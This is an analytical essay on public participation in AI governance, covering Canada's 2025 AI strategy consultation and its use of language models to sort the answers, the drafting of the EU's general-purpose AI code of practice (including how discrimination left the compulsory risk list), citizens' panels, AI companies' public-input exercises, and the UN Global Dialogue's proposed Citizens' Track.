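Canada's call had a high turnout but still fell short, which suggests that low turnout was not the main fault of the other three. The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted people on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 took part, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), or about 270 per million people, 14 times the Australian rate. The department described it as the largest public consultation in its history.

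The participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six per person. They were far from representative of the country. ISED's online summary, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, reports that 35% of them were in information technology or cyber security. The department had asked how to speed up safe adoption, help Canadian AI companies grow, strengthen the country's own computing infrastructure and build public trust.

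Alongside the public consultation, the Canadian government asked a task force of 28 people for advice. In The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025), the law professor Teresa Scassa complained that the group leaned towards business and the adoption of AI. As a fix, a coalition of charities and social enterprises proposed a council for civil society and communities that would work beside the task force, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*.

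Other groups rejected the whole exercise. *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025) called it "deeply misguided" and asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026 and appoint a more representative task force. The signatories included about 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). The government did not extend the public deadline.

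Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, gives the best reason to think the deadline mattered, which is that short consultations favour people with time and resources. A large company can assign someone to write a response within a week, whereas a small charity may need its board's approval, and a parent with a full-time job may not hear about the consultation until it is over. A consultation can therefore receive a record number of responses and still underrepresent people with less time or fewer resources.

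### Four language models read the answers

Aaronson and Moreno suggest that governments use language models to analyse large numbers of comments. ISED did this with four models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which cleaned the text of the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. People had written the answers, so this was a more modest use of AI than having software agents stand in for the public.

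Canadian officials had already used Microsoft Copilot to help summarise online submissions in 2024, after removing the names of people and companies, according to the Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

Using AI can save a department a lot of reading time. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,150 hours, more than a working year, to read all 64,600. A department might instead read only a sample, or only the submissions from organisations it recognised. A model at least processes every answer, including those from private individuals. But a team of ten could have read everything in about six weeks, and ISED took three months to publish its summary even with the models' help.

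Sorting answers by theme can hide disagreement. Suppose 100 people write about schools, and 60 want AI tutors in every classroom while 40 want AI kept out. A model that sorts by subject will correctly put all 100 under "AI in education", and an official may then write that Canadians see education as a priority. Each step is accurate, but the official's summary leaves out the objection, much as Pandey and Saxena would predict.

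Something like this seems to have happened. ISED's online summary presents the themes as a list of things to do, such as "Integrate AI into education systems and lifelong learning", without giving the numbers for and against any of them. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) made the same complaint about the full report, accusing the government of leaving out part of what the results showed. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the technology news site BetaKit, found a public divided between hopes for the economy and fear of the risks. It also reported that a government spokesperson did not comment on how officials had weighted the responses.

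Outsiders also could not tell how well the models had done the job. BetaKit's critical article *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* lists what ISED had not made clear, including the prompts, the criteria for each category, how people had reviewed the results, and why the department needed four models. The choice of models is also a problem because the four companies that made them all have an interest in Canada's AI policy. There is no evidence that any model favoured its maker, but a department trying to build trust in AI could have expected people to ask whether one had.

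ISED published a dataset from the consultation, which allows others to repeat the analysis. With little extra work, it could also have had two people classify a random sample of 500 answers by hand and published how often the models' classifications matched theirs, particularly on answers that opposed the use of AI.

### The People's Consultation and the case for speed

In January 2026, civil society groups launched their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI. BCCLA (2026), a civil liberties association in British Columbia, gave two of the reasons: the government's questions had put economic benefits ahead of AI's harms, and software rather than public officials was assessing the answers. The organisers invited people to say "whether–and how–" Canada should adopt and govern AI.

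ISED had asked how to adopt AI faster and more safely, so a person who wanted less AI had to object to the question before answering it. The People's Consultation left room for that answer by asking whether to adopt AI. It was no more representative than ISED's consultation, because people who already distrusted the government's process were the most likely to take part. But because the two consultations asked different questions, reading both can be more informative than reading one, even though both are biased.

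The government argued for speed mainly by citing the pace of AI and Canada's need to compete and control its own technology. When the consultation began, AI minister Evan Solomon had promised a new strategy by the end of 2025, The Logic reported. Some industry leaders wanted him to go faster. They told Digital Journal they felt the strategy was moving slowly compared with how quickly businesses were adopting AI, and one interviewee wanted decisions on investment and government purchasing instead of more consultation.

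This argument has some merit. A strategy that arrives after companies have chosen American suppliers can do little to help Canadian ones, and delay also harms people who never respond to consultations. The sprint also showed that a month is long enough to attract thousands of responses.

The government's timetable weakens the argument, though. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dates the summary of responses to 2 February 2026, the closing date proposed in the open letter. The strategy, called *AI for All*, came out on 4 June, five months after the deadline that the hurried consultation was meant to meet. If ISED had granted the extension and then taken the same three months to summarise the responses, it would have finished in early May, about a month before the strategy came out. That would have left officials less time to use the results, but they could have begun with the responses that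 arrived in October.

ISED wrote that the submissions would "help guide policy decisions" but didn't commit to showing which decisions. Despite Canada's record turnout, its participants could therefore check little more about the effect of their submissions than Colombia's 73 participants could.

### A safety institute and a council

The sprint came too late to influence the decision to create a Canadian AI safety institute. The government had promised 50 million Canadian dollars for one in its 2024 budget and opened it that November, 11 months before the sprint. The government does not appear to have asked the public whether to create the institute or what it should study. "Safe AI and public trust" was one of the sprint's eight subjects, so people could have raised the institute's work there. But ISED's online summary mentions the institute only in a list of related links, and none of the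 themes it reports concerns which dangers the institute should look for.

On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney set up a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on developing the strategy. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists 13 members, including Yoshua Bengio. They advise on subjects including faster adoption, Canadian infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy, while ministers remain accountable for decisions. The council is supposed to be independent, but Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* that Carney would help set its agenda.

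AI by All's open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, followed within weeks. It sorted the members by background and found many from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting. It found nobody whom the government had clearly chosen to represent civil society, and no dedicated places for Indigenous peoples, unions, disabled people or young people. Carney's office had justified the council by citing the need for a wide range of "expertise and experience", and the letter quotes that phrase to criticise the membership.

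A government may reasonably want a small council of people who understand AI, and a member's job title is a poor guide to the advice they will give. Bengio, for example, has warned about AI's dangers more persistently than most campaigners. But the council's work also includes making sure that "all Canadians prosper", and someone who organises warehouse workers would know things about this that investors don't. Critics had made the same objection to the task force a year earlier, so the government had time to find such a person.

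The letter's first demand would mostly add stakeholders, but it also includes a separate arrangement for Indigenous peoples, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. Carney could not provide this simply by adding names to the list.

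## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that make AI models can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the code on 10 July 2025. About a thousand participants had debated three drafts over the previous nine months. Canada's AI consultation drew more than ten times as many people, but they answered general questions, whereas participants in the European process could dispute the wording of rules for frontier developers.

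### What the AI Act requires and what it leaves open

The act came into force on 1 August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others based on their abilities or reach. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

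These companies have four main duties: to test the model, including by attacking it; to assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its hardware from cyber attack. The code was supposed to specify how thorough the tests must be and exactly which risks a company must look for, because the act doesn't.

There are two accounts of why legislators left so much to a code. The drafters stressed that the technology changes quickly, and hoped that the code could be updated easily and serve until Europe had formal technical standards. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the decision followed heavy lobbying. In its account, negotiators for the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states met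 for 36 hours in December 2023, weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models, and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Both accounts could be true, because a code is easier to update than a law, and leaving safeguards to one may have helped the negotiators reach a deal by postponing their disagreements.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes civil society as "largely excluded" from crucial decisions in the negotiations over the act. That seems right about the final talks, which took place behind closed doors, but too strong about the Parliament's earlier work, which produced the rights assessment that campaigners had wanted for particular uses of AI.

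A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the AI Act by keeping the code's commitments. On its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

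### Nine months of drafting

The EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, organised the drafting and enforces the act's rules for these models. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran an opening consultation that drew 427 submissions by September. It appointed 13 outside experts to chair or co-lead four working groups. It chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, led the group on technical safety measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should organise their risk management. Of the other two groups, one covered the assessment of systemic risks and the other covered transparency and copyright.

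Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants discussed each one in online meetings and sent written comments, usually within about two weeks. The first draft received 354 written responses and the second 336.

About a thousand participants is roughly right, though the number depends on what one counts. The Commission regularly referred to around 1,000 stakeholders, including officials from member states and observers from abroad. The AI Office raised this to more than 1,400 in a closing message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations, which is compatible with the other figures if many organisations sent several people. But each of the first two drafts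 received only about 350 responses, so most participants probably listened more than they wrote.

The timetable was tight because the act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. They missed the deadline by ten weeks.

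### Who could propose, who could read and who decided

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Participants could suggest wording but could not vote on it. In *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission promised that a "balanced set" of participants would be invited to speak at each meeting and that everyone could answer polls. Others could submit questions beforehand and vote on them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews, the AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions but sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis.

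Participants could see which questions others had voted for, but apparently not one another's written comments. They also had no full list of who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Someone used AsktheEU, a website for requesting official documents, to ask the AI Office for lists of participants. This secrecy disadvantaged civil society groups more than the large developers, which already knew each other and had staff in Brussels.

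Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes they had been promised. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalled officials telling them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

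After the chairs finished the code, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to decide whether it was adequate. Each company then decided whether to sign, which gave the developers a kind of veto, because a code that none of them signed would have been useless. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

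### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Following one disputed item through the drafts best shows what influence participants had. Companies cannot assess every risk, so the chairs had to choose which ones each signatory must always examine. The main changes between drafts concerned large-scale discrimination.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
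|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On a list of optional risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it at the start but may drop it after analysis |

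Civil society groups were unhappy well before the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft's list of risks concentrated on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" and neglected already documented harms to rights. The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list but put privacy, surveillance and sexual images of children in a weaker category of risks to consider.

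Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the weaker category as well. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that the two companies had sent to member states, which made this request in identical words. The chairs made this change in the third draft. A company now had to consider discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee it, and to assess it fully only if the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

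A new model that recruiters use to rank job applications might mark down people with foreign names. The second draft would have required the developer to assess this kind of risk. Under the third, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier models because an older, much weaker model marks down the same names just as often, even though this wouldn't help the applicants.

The chairs explained that the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes this reply and takes it apart law by law:

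- Most of the AI Act's other protections apply to finished systems rather than to the models inside them, and a company that builds a system may be unable to correct a fault in someone else's model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the most powerful platforms, contains no assessment of risks to rights at all.

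CDT also disputed the premise that discrimination is unrelated to a model's advanced abilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who use it. The research covers only one dialect and comes from one study, but it shows that the chairs could not assume prejudice fades as models improve.

The most awkward objection came from people who had negotiated the law. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the agreement. The eight signatories included the Parliament's lead negotiator, several of his counterparts from other parties, and the Spanish minister who had negotiated for the member states. They called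 it "undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code, and asked her to reject the code if necessary.

The letter's signatories had a strong argument about legitimacy, since voters had elected most of them but none of the chairs. Their legal argument was weaker than the letter suggests. The act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact, for example on fundamental rights. The letter quotes the part about rights but omits the first condition, on which the chairs relied. However, the act's preamble also names harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that such models could pose. The act therefore supports both readings, and the dispute that legislators had not settled in 2023 passed to 13 experts who had no authority to settle it.

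How much the companies' lobbying mattered is unclear. The timing fits, and the change is exactly what they wanted, but the leaked papers were addressed to governments, and the chairs had a credible legal reason of their own. The political climate had also changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a month before the third draft, Virkkunen had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The companies were probably asking for something the Commission was increasingly inclined to give them.

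The final code restores part of what the third draft removed. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a copy of the text by one of the vice-chairs, a signatory must now draw on a list of examples when it identifies the risks its model could pose. The list includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and sexual images of children. The signatory then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic, partly by asking, as before, whether it is specific to advanced abilities. So the developer in the recruitment example must at least consider foreign names, but it can still decide that the risk isn't systemic.

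Critics had asked for this sort of change. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that the third draft treated rights as background information instead of telling companies where to start looking. The final text gives them a starting point. The chairs did not publicly connect the change with the letters, but protests from civil society and the law's own negotiators probably had some effect.

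### Both sides said the other had too much access

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, as only about thirty companies were invited to the provider workshops, while some 350 other organisations took part in the process. The working groups' chairs were mostly academics and policy researchers whom the Commission had appointed as independent experts. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, misleadingly describes the groups as "led by members of civil society".

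Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought access was much more unequal than it appeared from the numbers. The same thirty or so companies, nearly half of them American, could talk to the chairs in a small meeting, while everyone else had to compete for a place among the ten most popular questions. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave an even smaller group of leading American companies privileged access near the end, after the other participants had sent in their last comments.

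The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the team, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Another firm on the team belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several developers, and the third member, a think tank, had all the big American technology companies as paying members. Insiders said that the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that the groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

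There were good reasons to talk to developers separately. They know whether a proposed test is possible, and they may say more about their security when their rivals' customers and critics aren't listening. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the act had not required the Commission to include civil society. But these reasons don't explain why the minutes had to stay private or why civil society's workshop came last. The AI Office could easily have held it before the second draft.

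When the code came out, Dawn reported that officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had watered it down. Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes" and that they were trying to make the process as transparent as possible. In their closing statement, the safety chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but considered their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

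The companies did not get everything they wanted. CDT, one of the third draft's harshest critics, welcomed that draft's stronger requirement for independent outside assessments, and the final code keeps a version of it. On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that it still imposed "a disproportionate burden". The American government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Euronews (2025). Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs found the right balance, since everyone in a negotiation has a reason to sound disappointed.

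Some civil society participants considered leaving, and Reporters Without Borders did. Others feared that staying would help officials present a weak code as everyone's work, but that the minimum standards would fall further if they left. This dilemma is common in consultations where outsiders can comment but can't block anything.

### A large process without the public

For the participating organisations, the drafting came closer to "involve" on the IAP2 scale than any of the summits or calls for comment did. They saw the text several times while it could still change. In the second draft, the chairs added boxes explaining what they had changed and why. Neither the British nor the Canadian government had done this for the institute or strategy it was creating.

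The general public had a much smaller role. Anyone could read the drafts on a website that Zacherl built, which included a plain explanation and answers to common questions, but the survey for comments on the third draft went only to registered participants and observers. There was no citizens' panel, and nobody surveyed Europeans on which risks they would want a company to examine. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even people who praised the process as inclusive found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. Members of the public, without an organisation's policy staff to help them, would have found it harder still.

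Civil society groups raised concerns that many people share, such as privacy and the safety of children, but these groups are not the public. CDT's members did not vote on its view of the Digital Services Act. Nobody asked the European public, some of whom would surely have sided with the chairs and wanted a short list devoted to catastrophes.

The final code requires each company to define levels of risk, justify them, and explain how it decides which are acceptable. The company must also give the AI Office its full safety framework, so officials can now challenge its reasoning. This is an advance on the voluntary commitments companies made at Seoul. But, as under those commitments, each company still proposes how much risk is acceptable and does not have to give the public a say.

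The code lists "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" among the methods a company can use to study risks, but does not require any of them. The public may also learn little about the results, because companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

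### Signatures and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and China's Zhipu, which had both made the Seoul promises, were not on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened that the company would not sign without significant changes.

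The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The Commission describes no similar body for civil society. The meetings in which companies and officials work out what the code means in practice could matter as much as the drafting did, but the other 350 organisations do not seem able to attend them, even as listeners.

The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the office's powers over new models started in August 2026, and its powers over models already on the market start in August 2027. The office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

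That September, the Commission's page on the code did not mention any enforcement action. This is weak evidence either way, because the page is meant for companies considering signing, and the first requests for information may well be confidential. The EU had passed the law without hiring the experts to enforce it, and the safety chairs were already worried about whether the office could do the job. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and cited Britain's AISI, "which does not even have regulation to enforce", as the example of how to recruit them.

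Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies had been pressing for delay before the code appeared. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a wider package to simplify digital rules. It had invited comments from anyone for about four weeks that autumn. But the subject was simplification, so anyone who wanted stricter duties had to start by disputing the premise, as a Canadian who wanted less AI had to. The proposal mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses and left the core duties of frontier developers in place.

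The code will also need revision. The safety chairs recommended a review about every two years, with contributions from stakeholders and independent experts, but did not mention the public. They thought the review need not be as thorough as the original drafting. Even in a shorter review, reviewers could ask the public whether a company should be free to ignore discrimination because older models discriminate too, since answering that takes no technical training.

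## Citizens' panels and the proposals for a global assembly

A citizens' panel is a small citizens' assembly whose members are chosen by lottery. The European Commission did not use one when it organised its code of practice, but others have run panels on AI since 2023, and AI companies have tried similar methods on their own questions. In 2026 campaigners proposed linking such panels to the United Nations. Two prominent supporters of assemblies went further, proposing a global assembly to help slow the AI race.

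### How a panel works

Organisers usually hold the lottery in two rounds. They first invite a large random sample of addresses or phone numbers, and most recipients ignore the invitation. They then draw a panel from those who accept, matching it to the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. This corrects only for the characteristics they match on. If people who dislike technology are more likely to ignore the invitation, the panel can match the census and still view AI more favourably than the public does.

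Members then hear from witnesses who disagree with each other, and can question them. Organisers often ask an advisory group with varied views to check that the evidence is balanced. Most discussion takes place in small groups, where facilitators stop the most talkative people from taking over. The groups bring their ideas to the whole panel, which edits them into recommendations and usually votes on them.

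Taiwan used a form of citizens' panel in 2024 to address fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes of famous people. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do. It then chose 447 people who mirrored the population and put them at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its supporters convinced the rest of their table. AI software helped run the discussions but did not take part in them.

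That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement, which was one of the assembly's ideas. This is an insider's account of a success, since Tang's ministry ran the exercise, and the law might have passed anyway because the scams were so unpopular. But the members discussed a specific problem before the law was written, and the government that consulted them could draft legislation.

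Over 1,000 assemblies and panels have met worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* The organisation promotes assemblies and thinks they reduce polarisation and build trust, but accepts that they are slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

### A panel in London and a panel in Brussels

Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter about the Bletchley Park summit, convened the People's Panel on AI in London during the week of the summit. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects assembly members by lottery, recruited 11 people to reflect the diversity of the population. They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a programme of events held around the summit, and discussed them with professional facilitators. Because the talks belonged to an existing programme, the panel's organisers had less control than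 usual over the balance of the evidence.

On the last day the members presented their recommendations to people from government, business and civil society. They wanted a global body for AI in which citizens would sit alongside governments, scientists, companies and unions. In Britain, they wanted a system of AI governance centred on citizens, training to help people work with AI, and a continuing national conversation. The governments at Bletchley had already issued their declaration when the panel presented these recommendations. The British government had not commissioned the panel and does not seem to have published a reply.

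Belgium's panel had more official support. The Belgian government convened it while holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Over three weekends between February and April 2024, 60 randomly selected citizens discussed how the EU should deal with AI. Broadly, they saw AI as a useful tool that humans had to keep under control, and they wanted clear rules and better education about it. The government intended their conclusions to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years, but no EU institution had promised to adopt them or to explain a refusal. Negotiators had also settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

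A smaller panel is more likely to leave out minority groups. In a purely random draw of 11 people, there is a 31% chance that a group making up a tenth of the population will have no member. With 60 people, the chance is about 0.2%. Organisers can use the second round of the lottery to guarantee a place for any group on their list, but a panel of 11 has few places to guarantee. Its members could still produce good ideas, but a minister who disliked them could easily object that 11 other people might have had different ones.

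Both panels were asked very broad questions and gave similarly broad answers. A government can agree that humans should control AI without changing any policy. The Taiwanese assembly discussed what to do about one kind of advertisement, so anyone can compare its ideas with the law.

### When the companies ask

The AI companies have consulted far more people than took part in either panel. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, reviews the companies' efforts in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

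- **OpenAI** funded ten teams in 2023, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore advised the programme and writes that it never came close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support.
- **Anthropic** worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to collect principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. A model trained on them was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used the company's model, Claude, and what they hoped to use it for.
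- **Meta** held online discussions in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, covered subjects such as how open chatbots should be with their users.

Anthropic's first exercise is the most impressive because the company used people's answers to train a model and researchers measured the result. No government consultation on AI has had such a direct effect. A company that trains a model can change the model's behaviour within weeks, whereas a government would have to persuade or compel the company to do so.

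However, the companies chose the questions and had no obligation to follow the answers. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a critique of OpenAI's programme, calls the approach too "anodyne" and argues that the discussions would centre on questions the laboratories already regarded as "a massive pain in the arse". A company may be happy to let the public decide how its chatbot should talk about abortion, since any answer will annoy somebody, but it is much less likely to ask the public whether it should train the next model.

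Landemore's account also shows how little the companies had bound themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. A small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but without a public exercise like the one in 2023. Anthropic had every right to do this, but the 2023 participants had no promise to hold the company to when it wrote the next version.

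The funding may also influence research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* describes lotteries and deliberation as the dominant approach in prominent work on AI and democracy, and notes they have inspired AI laboratories to fund research. A laboratory can support a lottery-based panel without giving up any power, whereas supporting a union or a new regulator would mean giving some up.

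### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations took longer than the companies to prepare a forum on AI, but nearly every country is a member. António Guterres, the secretary-general, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. All 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

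Attendance figures differ. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published that month, reports that the co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' later official summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 outside organisations. The later participant figure may include people who registered late or followed online.

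Guterres opened the meeting by telling delegates that the question was "whether we will govern it together – or let it govern us", according to the UN agency for digital technology, the ITU (2026). The speakers the ITU had named in advance were all diplomats or UN officials, including the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, and the heads of the ITU and UNESCO. The notice mentioned "AI leaders" from companies, universities and civil society without naming them. The programme reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours of the first morning's high-level debate and everyone else one hour.

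Outsiders had more influence over the preparations. The co-chairs held online and in-person consultations for months and invited written submissions. They asked what the Dialogue should discuss, but also how it should work and whether it would add anything to existing forums. None of the summit hosts had asked such basic questions so early. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They add that it remains unclear how far the organisers will use the answers.

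On 31 July, five coalitions of civil society groups jointly assessed the meeting in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed it as "an important start" and praised the co-chairs, but found too few women and Indigenous people represented and too few chances to talk directly with governments. Their requests include help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of panel changes, which suggests that some speakers had much less.

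Aneja and Gupta are more worried about what the Dialogue can achieve. It has no power to turn discussions into obligations, and many of the harms on its agenda were already well documented. The United States, which has the most important AI companies, stayed away. Even the Dialogue's purpose and its relation to the summits remained unclear, according to Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. The co-chairs' summary is supposed to help set the agenda for the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. Few governments would find its points of "emerging convergence" hard to accept. They include AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

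The Dialogue changed little for the general public. Apart from governments, the official summary counts organisations, not individuals, so a member of the public would have needed an organisation to pass on their views on AI.

### The Citizens' Track

A group of campaigners and researchers used the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to propose a Citizens' Track, a permanent way for ordinary people to take part. The idea comes from climate policy. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), an invitation to a meeting in April, cites a similar track that organisers launched at COP30, the UN climate conference of 2025. The group made its case in the Dialogue's written consultation. Davies (2026) wrote in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that there is an appetite among people across the world to be included in the debate.

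The white paper followed at an official side event in Geneva, a breakfast meeting with an online audience. Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a system that would connect communities' own assemblies on AI with deliberation across borders. International bodies would create "docking points" in their procedures, where they would hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. The white paper also calls for funders to pay for the assemblies and the organisations that would link them, and for practitioners to share good evidence and materials.

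A docking point might be a morning in New York when members of assemblies in Nairobi, Lima and Leeds present their conclusions on AI in schools before ministers discuss the subject. Someone with authority would then be expecting the results, which was not the case for either European panel. But hearing and considering evidence falls short of "consult" on the IAP2 scale, which also requires the decision-maker to report what difference the evidence made. The campaigners could ask the co-chairs to meet this requirement by publishing a reply to each set of recommendations. This would demand little of the UN and would not require any government to give up power.

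There is evidence to support the proposal. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants. That is an average of about 2,500 per project, so many of them must have taken part in something much larger and probably less intensive than a citizens' panel. The case book shows that participation on AI is possible in many countries, but a different kind of study would be needed to show how often governments acted on the results.

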